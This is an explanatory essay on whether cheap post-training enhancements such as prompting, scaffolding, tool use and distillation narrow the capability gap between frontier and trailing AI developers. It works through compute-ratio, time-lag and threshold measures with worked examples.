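# Do Cheap Enhancements Narrow the Gap Between Frontier and Trailing AI Developers?

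## What is in dispute, and who the parties are

Cheap enhancements are techniques that raise the capability of an AI model after its initial training, at a small fraction of what that training cost. Examples include better instructions, access to a web browser, software that breaks a task into steps, and short periods of further training. Researchers disagree about how these techniques affect the gap between frontier developers (the companies whose models are among the most capable at a given date) and trailing developers (anyone building or modifying AI systems below that level). Some argue that the techniques let developers with little computing power catch up. Others argue that frontier developers apply the same techniques to stronger models and keep their lead. The answer matters to regulators because some proposals for governing AI would supervise only the few companies that can pay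 for very large training runs.

### How developers make a model

A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets their values. In pre-training, the first and usually the most expensive stage, the model processes huge amounts of text, mostly from the internet, and predicts what comes next. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), an interim assessment by 75 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives the example of predicting the 501st word of a Wikipedia article from the first 500. The predictions are random at first. Errors lead to small automatic adjustments of the parameters, and over trillions of words the predictions improve until the model has broad general knowledge.

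"Compute" is the usual word for the calculations this takes, and also for the chips that perform them. For language models a common approximation is

compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the model processes in training. A model with 13 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens needs about 8 × 10²² calculations, and that is far below frontier size. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, occupied 6,144 chips for 50 days. Pre-training runs now take weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the successor to the interim assessment, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

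Post-training is what developers do to a model after pre-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they continue training it on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as radiological images for a medical model. In reinforcement learning, they reward outputs that people prefer or that a program can confirm as correct. Developers then build the model into a larger system with a chat window, filters, search and other tools. When someone applies an enhancement to a model, that model is the enhancement's base model, even if it has already had a lot of post-training.

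The formula shows why many of these later steps need so little compute. Fine-tuning usually runs the same parameters over far fewer tokens, so its compute relative to pre-training is roughly the ratio of the two token counts. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) makes this kind of estimate for a range of published techniques. Researchers who taught GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to use a web browser trained it on 10 to 25 million tokens, compared with 300 billion in pre-training. This added about 0.01 percent to the pre-training compute. Techniques that only change the wording of the input need no training.

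Enhancements can require human labour as well as compute. One team collected 800,000 human judgements on the individual steps of mathematical solutions, which would take more than a thousand hours even at five seconds each. Some techniques also increase inference compute, which a model uses each time someone runs it. And a large part of post-training is no longer cheap. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, and systems that reason at length before answering also need more resources in training. A frontier developer's own reinforcement learning may therefore be far too expensive to count as a cheap enhancement.

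### Five kinds of enhancement

Davidson and colleagues sort enhancements into tool use, prompting, scaffolding, solution selection and data generation. The categories overlap, and working systems often combine several.

Tool use means teaching a model to operate something outside itself, such as a web browser. To build WebGPT, researchers recorded about 6,200 demonstrations of people looking up answers on the web, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the recordings.

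Prompting changes only the text that goes into the model. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user includes a few questions with worked solutions, and the model writes out intermediate steps for a new question before it answers. This helps most with arithmetic and logic, where models often make mistakes if they answer immediately.

Scaffolding is software around a model that organises the model's work and passes information between calls to it. Language Agent Tree Search (LATS) has the model propose several next moves on a programming problem, tests the resulting code, prompts the model to comment on what failed, and continues from the most promising attempt. It can make 80 calls where ordinary prompting makes one, with five proposals at each of up to eight levels and two calls per proposal.

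In solution selection, a system generates many answers and picks one. In an experiment on school mathematics, researchers had a model attempt 7,500 practice problems, then fine-tuned a copy of it, called a verifier, to predict which attempts were right. In the test, the original model wrote 100 solutions to each problem and the verifier chose one.

Data generation produces better material for fine-tuning. Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model, was trained to imitate detailed explanations that two stronger OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, gave in answer to millions of questions. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Other methods in this category need no stronger model. In one, a model writes programming puzzles and solutions, a computer runs the code, and the solutions that work become new training data.

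The estimates by Davidson and colleagues show how differently the costs fall:

| Example | Kind | One-time compute, as a share of original training | Compute per use, against the unenhanced model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Tool use | about 0.01% | unchanged |
| Chain of thought | Prompting | none | up to 10 times |
| LATS | Scaffolding | none | about 80 times |
| Verifier | Solution selection | about 0.05% | about 200 times |
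| Orca | Data generation | about 2.5% | unchanged |

A small team that wants to solve one hard problem can easily afford 200 times the usual cost of a query. A company with millions of users would pay that much on every query, so the same technique may be cheap for the team and expensive for the company.

These examples date from 2021 to 2023, and developers have since built some of them into their models. They now train reasoning models to produce a chain of thought without a special prompt, so an outsider who adds the old prompt probably gains much less than in 2022.

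### The claim and the reply

Davidson and colleagues concluded from these costs that a wider range of actors could extend the capabilities of frontier models, possibly in ways nobody anticipated. Few organisations could pay for a pre-training run like GPT-4's, whose compute Davidson's group put at around $50 million. Far more could afford an enhancement, and most of the enhancements in the group's survey improved test results as much as increasing training compute at least fivefold would have. Bengio's group went a little further in the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, writing that even "low-resource actors" could advance frontier capabilities by developing better post-training methods. Their report adds little independent support, because the gains quoted there (equivalent to more than 5 times the training compute, in some cases more than 20) are the same as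 those in the earlier survey.

LATS, a scaffold that uses extra compute at inference, shows why the idea is attractive. On one set of programming problems, HumanEval, GPT-3.5 with LATS outperformed its successor, GPT-4, with basic prompting, even though GPT-4 took an estimated ten times as much compute to train.

But GPT-4 can also run in the LATS scaffold, and then it has to be compared with GPT-3.5 again. Extending a frontier model is different from catching up with its developer. The gap narrows only if the frontier developer doesn't make the same improvement or gains less from it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research institute that tracks AI trends, argues that a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold if both sides benefit equally from an enhancement.

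Suppose the frontier developer trains with 100 units of compute and the trailing developer with 10, and a new technique improves each developer's model as much as a tenfold increase in compute would. The trailing developer's model now performs like one trained with 100 units, matching the old frontier, while the frontier model performs like one trained with 1,000. The trailing developer has made progress but is still behind by a factor of ten. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, by Heim and Pilz, describes the same two effects when training costs fall in general: more groups can reproduce existing capabilities, while large investors use the savings to push the frontier forward. The paper behind that article, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Pilz, Heim and Brown, calls these the access effect and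 the performance effect.

The reply depends on the assumption that frontier and trailing developers gain equally from enhancements, but either group might gain more. Davidson and colleagues noted that larger models often benefit more from enhancements than smaller ones, which would widen the gap. Distillation would narrow it, because it requires a stronger model as a teacher, and the developer of the strongest model doesn't have one.

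Another argument for convergence is sometimes confused with this one. A brief from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy (MIT IDE, 2026) predicts that "meek" models, which are trained with modest resources, will approach the best models because each additional dollar of training compute buys less improvement than the last. That could be true even if nobody found another cheap enhancement, so evidence for it does not establish what effect enhancements have.

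### Three trailing parties

Trailing developers start from different models, and the answer may differ with the starting point.

A laboratory with about a tenth of the frontier's compute pre-trains its own models. Epoch AI calls such companies "compute-poor" and gives the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI as examples. In 2025 Anthropic, a frontier developer, spent over ten times as much on compute as the two combined. Wu and Ho (2026), in Epoch AI's *How do Chinese AI companies make money?*, find that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The example of 100 units against 10 fits this laboratory well. The laboratory has the staff and chips to use all five kinds of enhancement, but so does its frontier competitor, so it gains ground only through methods that favour the side with less compute.

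Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, so a team that adapts one does no pre-training, because somebody else has already paid for it. The team can then do a surprising amount with little money. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), a test from March of that year, AI agents had ten hours on a single chip to improve small open-weight models. They beat human engineering on some narrow tasks with clear scores but fell short of the broad post-training that expert teams achieve. By October, *Athanor* (2026) described a system in which four agents worked for 104 hours, at a cost of about $12,000, on Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with about four billion parameters. The model's average on six tasks rose from 15.9 to 67.3, compared with 66.5 for the version that Alibaba had post-trained itself. On a second set of tasks that the developers had held back, the new model scored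 48.2 and Alibaba's scored 47.9.

That is strong evidence that post-training a small model no longer takes a large company, but weak evidence about the frontier, because the comparison was with Alibaba's post-training of the same small model and the agents doing the work were themselves frontier systems. How close such a team can get to the frontier depends heavily on the best model it can download. Open-weight models tend to lag closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The supply of open-weight models also depends on other companies, some of which, including Meta, have gone back and forth on whether to release their weights.

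A customer building on a closed model has no such handicap at the start. The customer pays to use the model through its developer's service, which is the only way to reach it. Customers can write prompts, build scaffolds, connect tools and choose among outputs, but they can change the parameters only if the developer sells fine-tuning. One research group connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment and built an agent that planned and carried out chemical syntheses. For such customers, the claim that low-resource actors advance the frontier can be literally true, since they may get a frontier model to do something its developer's own product does not.

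The customer has this advantage on terms set by the developer, which can inspect inputs and outputs, restrict certain uses, limit how often the customer calls the model, and keep its most powerful models for itself or selected clients. A company that releases an open-weight model has none of these controls over people who have downloaded it, because it cannot recall the model.

### The order of judgement

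To decide between the claim and the reply, a reader first has to settle what "gap" means. In the example of 100 units and 10, the trailing developer reached the old frontier level but the ratio stayed the same, so the answer depends on the measure. The second question is how much an enhancement helps, and how far to trust the estimates. Both questions come before a third, which is whether the trailing developer gains more from a technique than the frontier developer does. Distillation needs separate treatment under this third question because frontier models supply the training material.

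These questions are about mechanism, and their answers have to be tested against the record. That means measuring how far open-weight models have trailed closed ones, and working out whether cheap enhancements or bigger training runs explain the changes. The last question, about danger, depends less on who is ahead. If a certain level of capability is enough to help someone build a biological weapon, a trailing developer can reach that level while still far behind the frontier.

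## Choosing which gap to measure

There are four main ways to measure the gap between frontier and trailing developers: the compute ratio, the score gap, the time lag, and the date when a developer passes an absolute threshold.

### Four measures

The compute ratio is the frontier developer's effective compute divided by the trailing developer's. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. For example, a model trained with 10 units of compute has 50 units of effective compute after an enhancement equivalent to a fivefold increase. The ratio has to use effective compute because improving the prompt doesn't change the number of calculations in a finished training run.

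The score gap is the difference between the best frontier score and the best trailing score on one scale at one date. The scale can be a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, but a single benchmark works poorly for comparisons over several years. Epoch AI points out that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models answer nearly every question correctly and their scores bunch together at the top. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

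The time lag is the time between a frontier model first reaching a level and a trailing model reaching it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (GitHub user yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates it by taking the trailing model's release date and subtracting the earliest date on which any proprietary model had scored at least as high. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI, scored 51 on an index that combines several hard benchmarks. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, which is the time lag. The best closed model in June 2026, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, so the score gap was 9 points.

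An absolute threshold is a fixed level of capability that matters in itself, wherever the frontier stands. The relevant measure is the date when a given developer reaches it, or the number of developers who have. Counts based on an absolute threshold can differ greatly from counts based on distance to the frontier. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, found this when they forecast how many models would fall under different legal definitions. The European Union's AI Act places extra obligations on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. About 30 public models exceeded that threshold in April 2025, and Kumar and Manning expected between 103 and 306 to exceed it by the end of 2028. Their median forecast for models within a factor of ten of the largest training run stayed at 14 to 16 a year.

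Compute is only a proxy for capability, and the forecast leaves out companies that modify an existing model, for instance by adding scaffolding. Kumar and Manning note that the number of regulated models could therefore be higher.

### Access and performance

Pilz and colleagues give the clearest account of why these measures come apart. In their model a developer invests *i* dollars in training. The price performance of hardware, *f_h*, determines how many operations the money buys, and the efficiency of the algorithms, *f_a*, determines what performance *p* those operations produce:

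p = f_a(f_h(i))

Over time chips deliver more operations per dollar and algorithms need fewer operations for the same result, so the same investment yields better performance. On a graph of performance against investment, the whole curve moves up and to the left. A given level of performance then costs less, which is the access effect, and a given budget yields better performance, which is the performance effect. Both effects come from the same shift, so evidence that old capabilities have become cheap doesn't by itself show that anyone has caught up.

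The access effect can be very fast. Training a program to recognise photographs with 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. For language models, the usual estimate is that the pre-training compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts the fall at 16 to 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025, with post-training included. A developer that has a tenth of the frontier's compute and never gets more would need about 25 months to match today's frontier at the threefold rate, but only 7 to 10 months at MIRI's rates.

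Pilz and colleagues then follow three kinds of developer: a large investor trying to advance the frontier, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. At the start, none of them can afford the level of performance that some capability X requires. The large investor reaches it after one round of efficiency improvements, the company after two, and the individual after three. All three are on the same curve at any one time, and performance rises with investment, so the large investor is always at the highest point and is the first to discover whatever lies just beyond the frontier. In the version that Heim and Pilz draw, the large investor already has a more dangerous capability, Y, by the time the company reaches X.

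The result depends on three simplifying assumptions: every developer keeps its spending constant, all of them get the same efficiency improvements, and each can use only models it has trained itself. In reality, the largest investors have raised their spending faster than others and keep some of their algorithms secret. Both widen the gap, while the release of open weights narrows it.

The model treats a cheap enhancement as an improvement in algorithmic efficiency. The claim that equal improvements preserve the frontier's lead is about improvements that multiply each developer's effective compute by the same factor. Pilz and colleagues took the two effects from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which considers what would happen if AI systems could learn from less data. In that paper, an improvement can either multiply the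 data a developer has or add a fixed amount, as when a system learns partly from simulated examples. The same distinction applies to compute. If one developer has 10 units of compute and another has 1, an enhancement that multiplies both by five leaves the ratio at 10. An enhancement that gives each the equivalent of 5 extra units leaves them with 15 and 6, and the ratio falls to 2.5.

### A worked example

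The numbers here are illustrative. The frontier developer has 10 units of effective compute and the trailing developer has 1. Both grow fivefold each year. The trailing developer will have 10 units when its compute has grown tenfold, and this takes

log 10 ÷ log 5 = 1.43 years

or about 17 months. That is the time lag. Suppose also that a model's score rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in effective compute, which makes the score gap 10 points, and that some dangerous use becomes possible at 125 units.

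The table compares the original situation with three that could follow a new enhancement: the enhancement is worth a fivefold increase in compute to both developers, it helps the trailing developer more, or it helps the frontier developer more.

| | No enhancement | 5× for both | 5× trailing, 2× frontier | 2× trailing, 5× frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute (frontier, trailing) | 10 and 1 | 50 and 5 | 20 and 5 | 50 and 2 |
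| Compute ratio | 10 | 10 | 4 | 25 |
| Score gap | 10 points | 10 points | 6 points | 14 points |
| Time lag | 17 months | 17 months | 10 months | 24 months |
| Frontier developer reaches 125 units | in 19 months | in 7 months | in 14 months | in 7 months |
| Trailing developer reaches 125 units | in 36 months | in 24 months | in 24 months | in 31 months |

When both developers gain fivefold, the ratio, the score gap and the lag stay the same. But the trailing developer reaches the dangerous level a year sooner, because a fivefold gain equals one year of its ordinary growth. The same is true of any threshold that was more than a year away, and it immediately passes any that was closer. In the last column, the frontier developer benefits more and all three measures get worse for the trailing developer, but the trailing developer still reaches the dangerous level five months sooner.

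The general formula for the ratio is

new ratio = old ratio × (frontier gain ÷ trailing gain)

and the lag, in years, follows from it:

time lag = log(ratio) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

The formula for thresholds is simpler. With enhancements, the trailing developer reaches a distant threshold log(trailing gain) ÷ log(yearly growth factor) years earlier. The formula doesn't include the frontier developer's gain, so the question of who gains more from enhancements, though decisive for the ratio, doesn't affect this date as long as the trailing developer gains something.

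The table shows the lags after the initial effect of adopting the enhancement has passed. If both developers adopted it on the same day, the measured lag would first drop sharply. With equal fivefold gains, the trailing developer would jump from 1 unit to 5, a level the frontier developer had passed only 5 months before. The lag would stay at 5 months for a while, then lengthen until, 17 months after adoption, it was back to 17 months. A short lag soon after a large shared advance may therefore be temporary.

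The lag that corresponds to a given ratio also depends a good deal on the assumed growth rate. Fivefold a year is close to the historical growth of compute in large training runs, which Kumar and Manning put at four to five times a year over the past decade, but it leaves out better algorithms. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses an estimate that algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute by a further 2.8 each year. Effective compute would then grow 14-fold a year, and a tenfold ratio would correspond to a lag of about 10 months.

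### Scales with a ceiling and scales without one

The score gap in the table stayed at 10 points because the example used a scale on which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Many scales don't have this property. Suppose the tasks consist of separate steps, and the trailing model fails at 1 percent of steps and the frontier model at 0.1 percent. On tasks of ten steps, the trailing model succeeds 90 percent of the time and the frontier model 99 percent, a gap of nine points. If both developers then cut their failure rates to a tenth, the success rates become 99 and 99.9 percent, a gap of 0.9 points.

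The gap can instead be measured by the length of task each model can complete half the time. Before the improvement, this is 69 steps for the trailing model and 693 for the frontier model. Afterward, it is 693 and 6,931. The gap grows from about 600 steps to more than 6,000, even though the frontier model has one-tenth of the trailing model's error rate per step both before and after.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, generalize this observation. They compare a developer that increases its spending exponentially to one that spends a fixed amount and benefits only from better chips and algorithms. On any scale with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers, the gap between the two eventually closes. On a scale without a limit, it closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which itself grows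 extremely slowly.

Their example is of two software engineers who use AI to write code. One has to check the code every few hours and wants as few mistakes as possible between checks. This engineer will eventually hardly notice the difference between an expensive model and a cheap one. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task and keeps benefiting from the larger model. It is hard to say that either engineer measures the gap wrongly.

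Even where the performance gap must eventually close, it can widen for years first. Gundlach and colleagues measured performance by loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. They compared a developer with a fixed budget of $1,000 with one that started at the same budget and multiplied it by about 3.6 each year. Under their assumptions, the gap in loss peaks a little over three years after the start. By the tenth year it has fallen to less than half of its peak, even though the compute ratio has kept growing and the richer developer is spending over 300,000 times as much.

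Most users care little about lower loss, and Gundlach and colleagues were unsure whether the result would hold for models that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves. Much recent progress has come from that kind of training, so I trust the shape of their curve more than its dates.

### When the frontier speeds up

People often quote the time lag as if a steady lag meant a steady gap in capability. That is true only while the frontier advances at a steady pace. On a scale where the frontier gains a certain number of points each year,

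score gap ≈ points gained per year × time lag in years

The frontier gained about 8 ECI points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI, which warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. A developer that always trails the frontier by six months would be 4 points behind at the old pace and 7.5 points behind at the new one. The gap in points would grow for six months after the acceleration and then stay at 7.5 unless the frontier sped up again.

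The same thing happens to the compute ratio. In the worked example, a lag of 17 months corresponded to a ratio of 10 because effective compute grew fivefold each year. If growth rose to tenfold a year and the lag stayed at 17 months, the ratio would be 27. A trailing developer that keeps its lag constant while the frontier accelerates must also speed up, and it still falls further behind on the other two measures. A slowdown at the frontier has the opposite effect, and the score gap shrinks without any special effort by the trailing developer.

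For real models, converting between a lag in months and a gap in points is only approximate. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January, and 8 ECI points behind. It puts the frontier's growth since September 2024 at 14 points a year, and at that rate four months would amount to fewer than 5 points. Part of the difference probably arises because new models raise the frontier in jumps. The first closed model to pass a given level usually passes it by some distance, so the measured lag begins later than it would if the frontier rose smoothly. It is also unclear how much practical ability an ECI point represents. The index orders models and spaces them according to a statistical model of test results, and a step from 150 to 155 need not represent the same increase in practical ability as one from 130 to 135.

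### When a small lead is worth a lot

A lead of a few points or months can be decisive or worthless. Pilz and colleagues identify several conditions that make the difference.

A performance ceiling makes a lead less valuable. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so a developer with a better one gains almost nothing. The ceiling can also come from the application. A voice-controlled device that recognises a fixed list of commands doesn't improve when its model gets better at rare words. In such cases the leader gains little from further progress, while other developers keep catching up.

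Improvements near a ceiling can still matter, however. Tucker and colleagues point out that when a system is reliable enough, other systems can be built on its output. A small improvement near the top can therefore benefit the leader more than a much larger one benefits a developer further down.

When a product must reach a performance threshold before it can sell widely, a small lead is valuable for a limited time. Self-driving cars have no mass market until they are safe enough, and the first company to reach that threshold has the market to itself until others follow. An efficiency gain that takes only one or two companies past the threshold will concentrate the market, even if every company has received the same gain.

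In direct competition, almost any lead may be enough to win. Pilz and colleagues mention financial trading, where a slightly faster trader can exploit an opportunity before the rest, and court cases, where the side with the better argument wins. Shared improvements don't change the ranking of competitors, so they don't affect who wins in a winner-take-all market.

In chess, for example, the value of a lead depends on the opponent. Fogelson and colleagues observe that any cheap smartphone can now beat a world champion. A stronger engine therefore adds nothing against a human, but it still helps against another engine.

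A lead is also worth more to a company that can apply it more widely. If a better recommendation system raises the time people spend on a service by 5 percent, a company with a hundred million users earns more from it than one with a hundred thousand. Even if cheap enhancements made two companies' models equally good, the companies could still earn different amounts from them.

### Matching the measure to the question

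For market competition, the right measure depends on what customers are buying. Many want a model for a particular job, such as sorting invoices, and will take the cheapest one that does it well enough. The job sets an absolute threshold, and once several developers have passed it, the frontier's lead no longer matters to these customers. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip and AI industries, describes the resulting fear among investors that "capable enough" open models at a fraction of the price would destroy frontier developers' profit margins. Other customers, including traders and companies that want to delegate the longest possible tasks, will pay for the best model available. The score gap is a better guide to their behaviour, provided the scale reflects what they value.

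A government asking how far its country is ahead usually wants to know how long it has before a rival can do the same things, which the time lag measures directly. But the lag reveals little about whether the lead will last. To judge that, the government also needs the compute ratio, the growth rates of both sides, and some idea of whether the capability has a ceiling. Fogelson and colleagues apply this to export controls on AI chips. Restricting a rival's compute can preserve a lead indefinitely if more capability is always useful, but it only delays the rival if the capability has a ceiling and the rival still benefits from better chips and algorithms. Fogelson and colleagues add that the gap between the United States and China could be growing on one reasonable measure and shrinking on another.

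For misuse, the absolute threshold matters most, because a dangerous model is just as useful to an attacker when a much better one exists elsewhere. The worked example is worrying by this measure, since an enhancement brought the trailing developer closer to the dangerous level in every column of the table, including the one where it fell further behind the frontier.

The frontier's lead affects the risk of misuse mainly by helping defenders. During the time lag, a frontier developer can warn others and prepare, and in some fields it can use its stronger model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them with a weaker one. Tucker and colleagues give the example of searching for software vulnerabilities, which both attackers and defenders can do. Whether wider access makes people less safe then depends on how quickly defenders adopt the tools and whether the field favours attack.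 Pilz and colleagues warn that in biology, even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one.

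## Measuring what an enhancement is worth

The worked example assumed that an enhancement was worth a fivefold increase in compute. Researchers call this factor the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times training compute would have to be multiplied to give the same improvement. It gives a common unit for comparing techniques tested on different benchmarks. A gain of ten percentage points on a mathematics test may represent a very different amount of progress from the same gain on a general-knowledge test, and neither number can be used directly in a compute ratio.

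### The calculation

Davidson and colleagues calculate the gain in four steps. They take the performance *p* of a model trained with compute *C*, then the performance *p\** of the same model with the enhancement. They estimate *C′*, the training compute with which an unenhanced model would reach *p\**. Then

compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

Estimating C′ is the hard part, because hardly anyone trains a new model just to measure it. If a developer has released several sizes of the same model, a researcher can plot their scores against training compute and read C′ off the curve. With only two sizes, the researcher can often still establish a minimum. If the small model with the enhancement outscores the large one without it, the gain is at least the ratio of the large model's training compute to the small one's.

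The verifier, a fine-tuned copy of a model that picks the best of 100 attempts at a school mathematics problem, shows how this works. Its developers tested it on two versions of GPT-3, with about 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. For comparison, they also fine-tuned both versions to write correct solutions. The small model with a verifier scored higher than the large model without one. Both had processed 300 billion tokens in pre-training, so their compute differs only by the number of parameters, which for the small model is 6.7 billion before rounding:

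175 ÷ 6.7 ≈ 26

The gain is therefore more than 26. How much more is unknown, because there was no larger model to compare.

The verifier's one-off training uses 0.05 percent of the original training compute, calculated as the ratio of 150 million fine-tuning tokens (7,500 problems, 100 solutions each, about 200 tokens per solution) to 300 billion pre-training tokens. Answering a new problem then takes about 200 times the compute of generating a single answer, because the model writes 100 solutions and the verifier rates all of them.

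A single answer from the large model takes only 26 times as much compute as one from the small model. The enhanced small model therefore takes about eight times as much compute to run as the large model it beats. If each token takes two operations per parameter, which is the usual approximation, the extra compute needed to run the small model would equal the saving in training compute after roughly 650 million problems.

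### The range in the 2023 survey

Davidson and colleagues examined fourteen techniques in this way. Most of the gains were above 5 and many were above 20, while fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent of the original training compute. The results all come from models released in 2023 or earlier, some as old as GPT-3.

The same technique could be worth a great deal on one task and nothing on another:

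| Technique | One-off compute, as a share of training | Largest gain | Gain on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (fine-tuning to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools) | about 0.1% | over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | none in translation |
| Retrieving similar text from a database | under 3.3% | about 43 on one text-prediction dataset | almost none on two others |
| Solved examples in the prompt | none | over 26 on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests | about 2 on two other tests |
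| Chain of thought | none | over 67 on joining letters taken from words | about 9 on school mathematics |
| Minerva (fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text) | about 10% | over 67 on the hardest mathematics | about 5 on easier tests |
| InstructGPT (fine-tuning on human demonstrations and preferences) | about 0.3% | over 3,900 in human ratings of its answers | none on many language tests |

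Extra pre-training usually improves a model at many things, whereas a calculator helps only with arithmetic. A model with a gain of 20 on arithmetic is therefore not equal overall to one trained with 20 times the compute. The formulas for the compute ratio and the time lag treat the two as equal, so they are most reliable for a single kind of task.

Some of the survey's biases push the figures up. The results come from the papers that introduced the techniques, and researchers tend to choose tests on which their method does well. When a benchmark allowed several comparisons, Davidson and colleagues generally kept the one with the highest gain. But many of the figures are minimums. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate, but thought that together they gave a fair idea of the typical benefit.

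### What a weak baseline does

The gain depends on how much the enhancement helps and also on how much extra training compute would have helped. Suppose a score rises by *s* points with every tenfold increase in compute, and an enhancement adds *g* points. Then

compute-equivalent gain = 10^(g ÷ s)

An enhancement that adds 10 points is worth a factor of about 3 if *s* is 20, and a factor of 100 if *s* is 5. The enhancement is equally useful in both cases, and the second factor is larger only because training a bigger model improves scores on that test less.

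The estimated gain from LATS, the scaffold that searches through possible next steps, is sensitive to the measured gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On HotpotQA, a test whose questions require combining several facts, LATS scored 39 points higher than a simpler scaffold called ReAct. GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5, with an estimated ten times the compute. Davidson and colleagues put these numbers into the formula and got a gain of about 400, which they called very uncertain. If GPT-4 had been 20 points ahead instead of 15, the gain would have been about 90.

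Minerva is a more extreme case. Comparing two models directly gives a gain of more than 67 on hard mathematics problems, while fitting a line through the scores gives 1,700. That figure rises to 1.2 million if the model also answers each problem many times and submits the most common answer. Davidson and colleagues considered some of these fitted values implausible. Very large gains can also refer to training runs that nobody could carry out because there isn't enough text.

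Badly trained comparison models have a similar effect. The original estimate for chain of thought used Google's PaLM models. The largest had seen too little text for its size, so it was weaker than its compute should have made it, which made the prompt look more valuable. Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with newer models that were probably better trained. The gain fell from about 9 to between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests, partly because most of these tests involved less mathematics. On the eighth test, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, and the calculation produced a meaningless 0.05, even though chain of thought helped the larger model a lot.

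Finally, a carelessly prompted baseline can inflate the result. In the InstructGPT experiment, people preferred answers from a well-prompted GPT-3 to those from an unprompted one by a wider margin than a 130-fold increase in model size would have produced. The figure of 3,900 compares the fine-tuned model with the prompted one. A comparison with the unprompted model would have wrongly attributed the prompt's gain to fine-tuning as well.

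### Reasoning training

The most important newer estimate concerns the training that turns an ordinary model into a reasoning model. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compared o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and training compute of OpenAI's models to estimate how much more compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions, the estimate was about nine times as much. Estimates for other tests and models ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of around 10.

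This gain is similar to the older ones but applies more widely. Only about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement, including one that involved guessing where a photograph was taken.

Reasoning also took more compute, however. Epoch AI thought that reasoning training had probably added less than 20 percent to the training compute of these early models, which could still be many times the 1 percent typical of the 2023 survey. Running the models took more compute too. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and turning on its "extended thinking" mode multiplied that by another 10 to 20, for a total of 20 to 60 times as many tokens per answer. Epoch AI attributed about half of the gain to training and half to longer thinking. Because the two parts multiply, each would contribute roughly a factor of 3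 to a tenfold gain.

The estimate is rough. It assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, which Anthropic has not explicitly confirmed. Epoch AI also had too little data to fit curves for Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok, so the estimates cover only models from OpenAI and Anthropic. This is a serious omission in a dispute about trailing developers, since Qwen and DeepSeek are among the main families of open-weight models.

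### Scaffolds on agent tasks

Agent tasks require a model to act over many steps, for example by searching the web and running code. A model can't attempt most of these tasks without a scaffold, so researchers have no unenhanced score from which to calculate a compute-equivalent gain. Instead, they compare one scaffold with another and report the difference in points.

Enhancements can make a large difference to a model's score. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five recent models in three scaffolds on 139 tasks for a general assistant. One scaffold was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, looks at the result and acts again. Another had the model write a complete plan before carrying it out, and the third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher in its best scaffold than in its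 worst. Starace also cites a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues in which better elicitation, meaning more effort to bring out a model's best performance, raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on a test of software repairs from 33 to 62.2 percent.

The 28-point difference excludes runs that failed because of a software fault. When Starace counted those runs as wrong answers, the difference was 14 points. The ReAct scaffold also had a different web tool from the other two, which may explain part of its lower score. GPT-5.5's scores varied by only 6 points on the same tasks.

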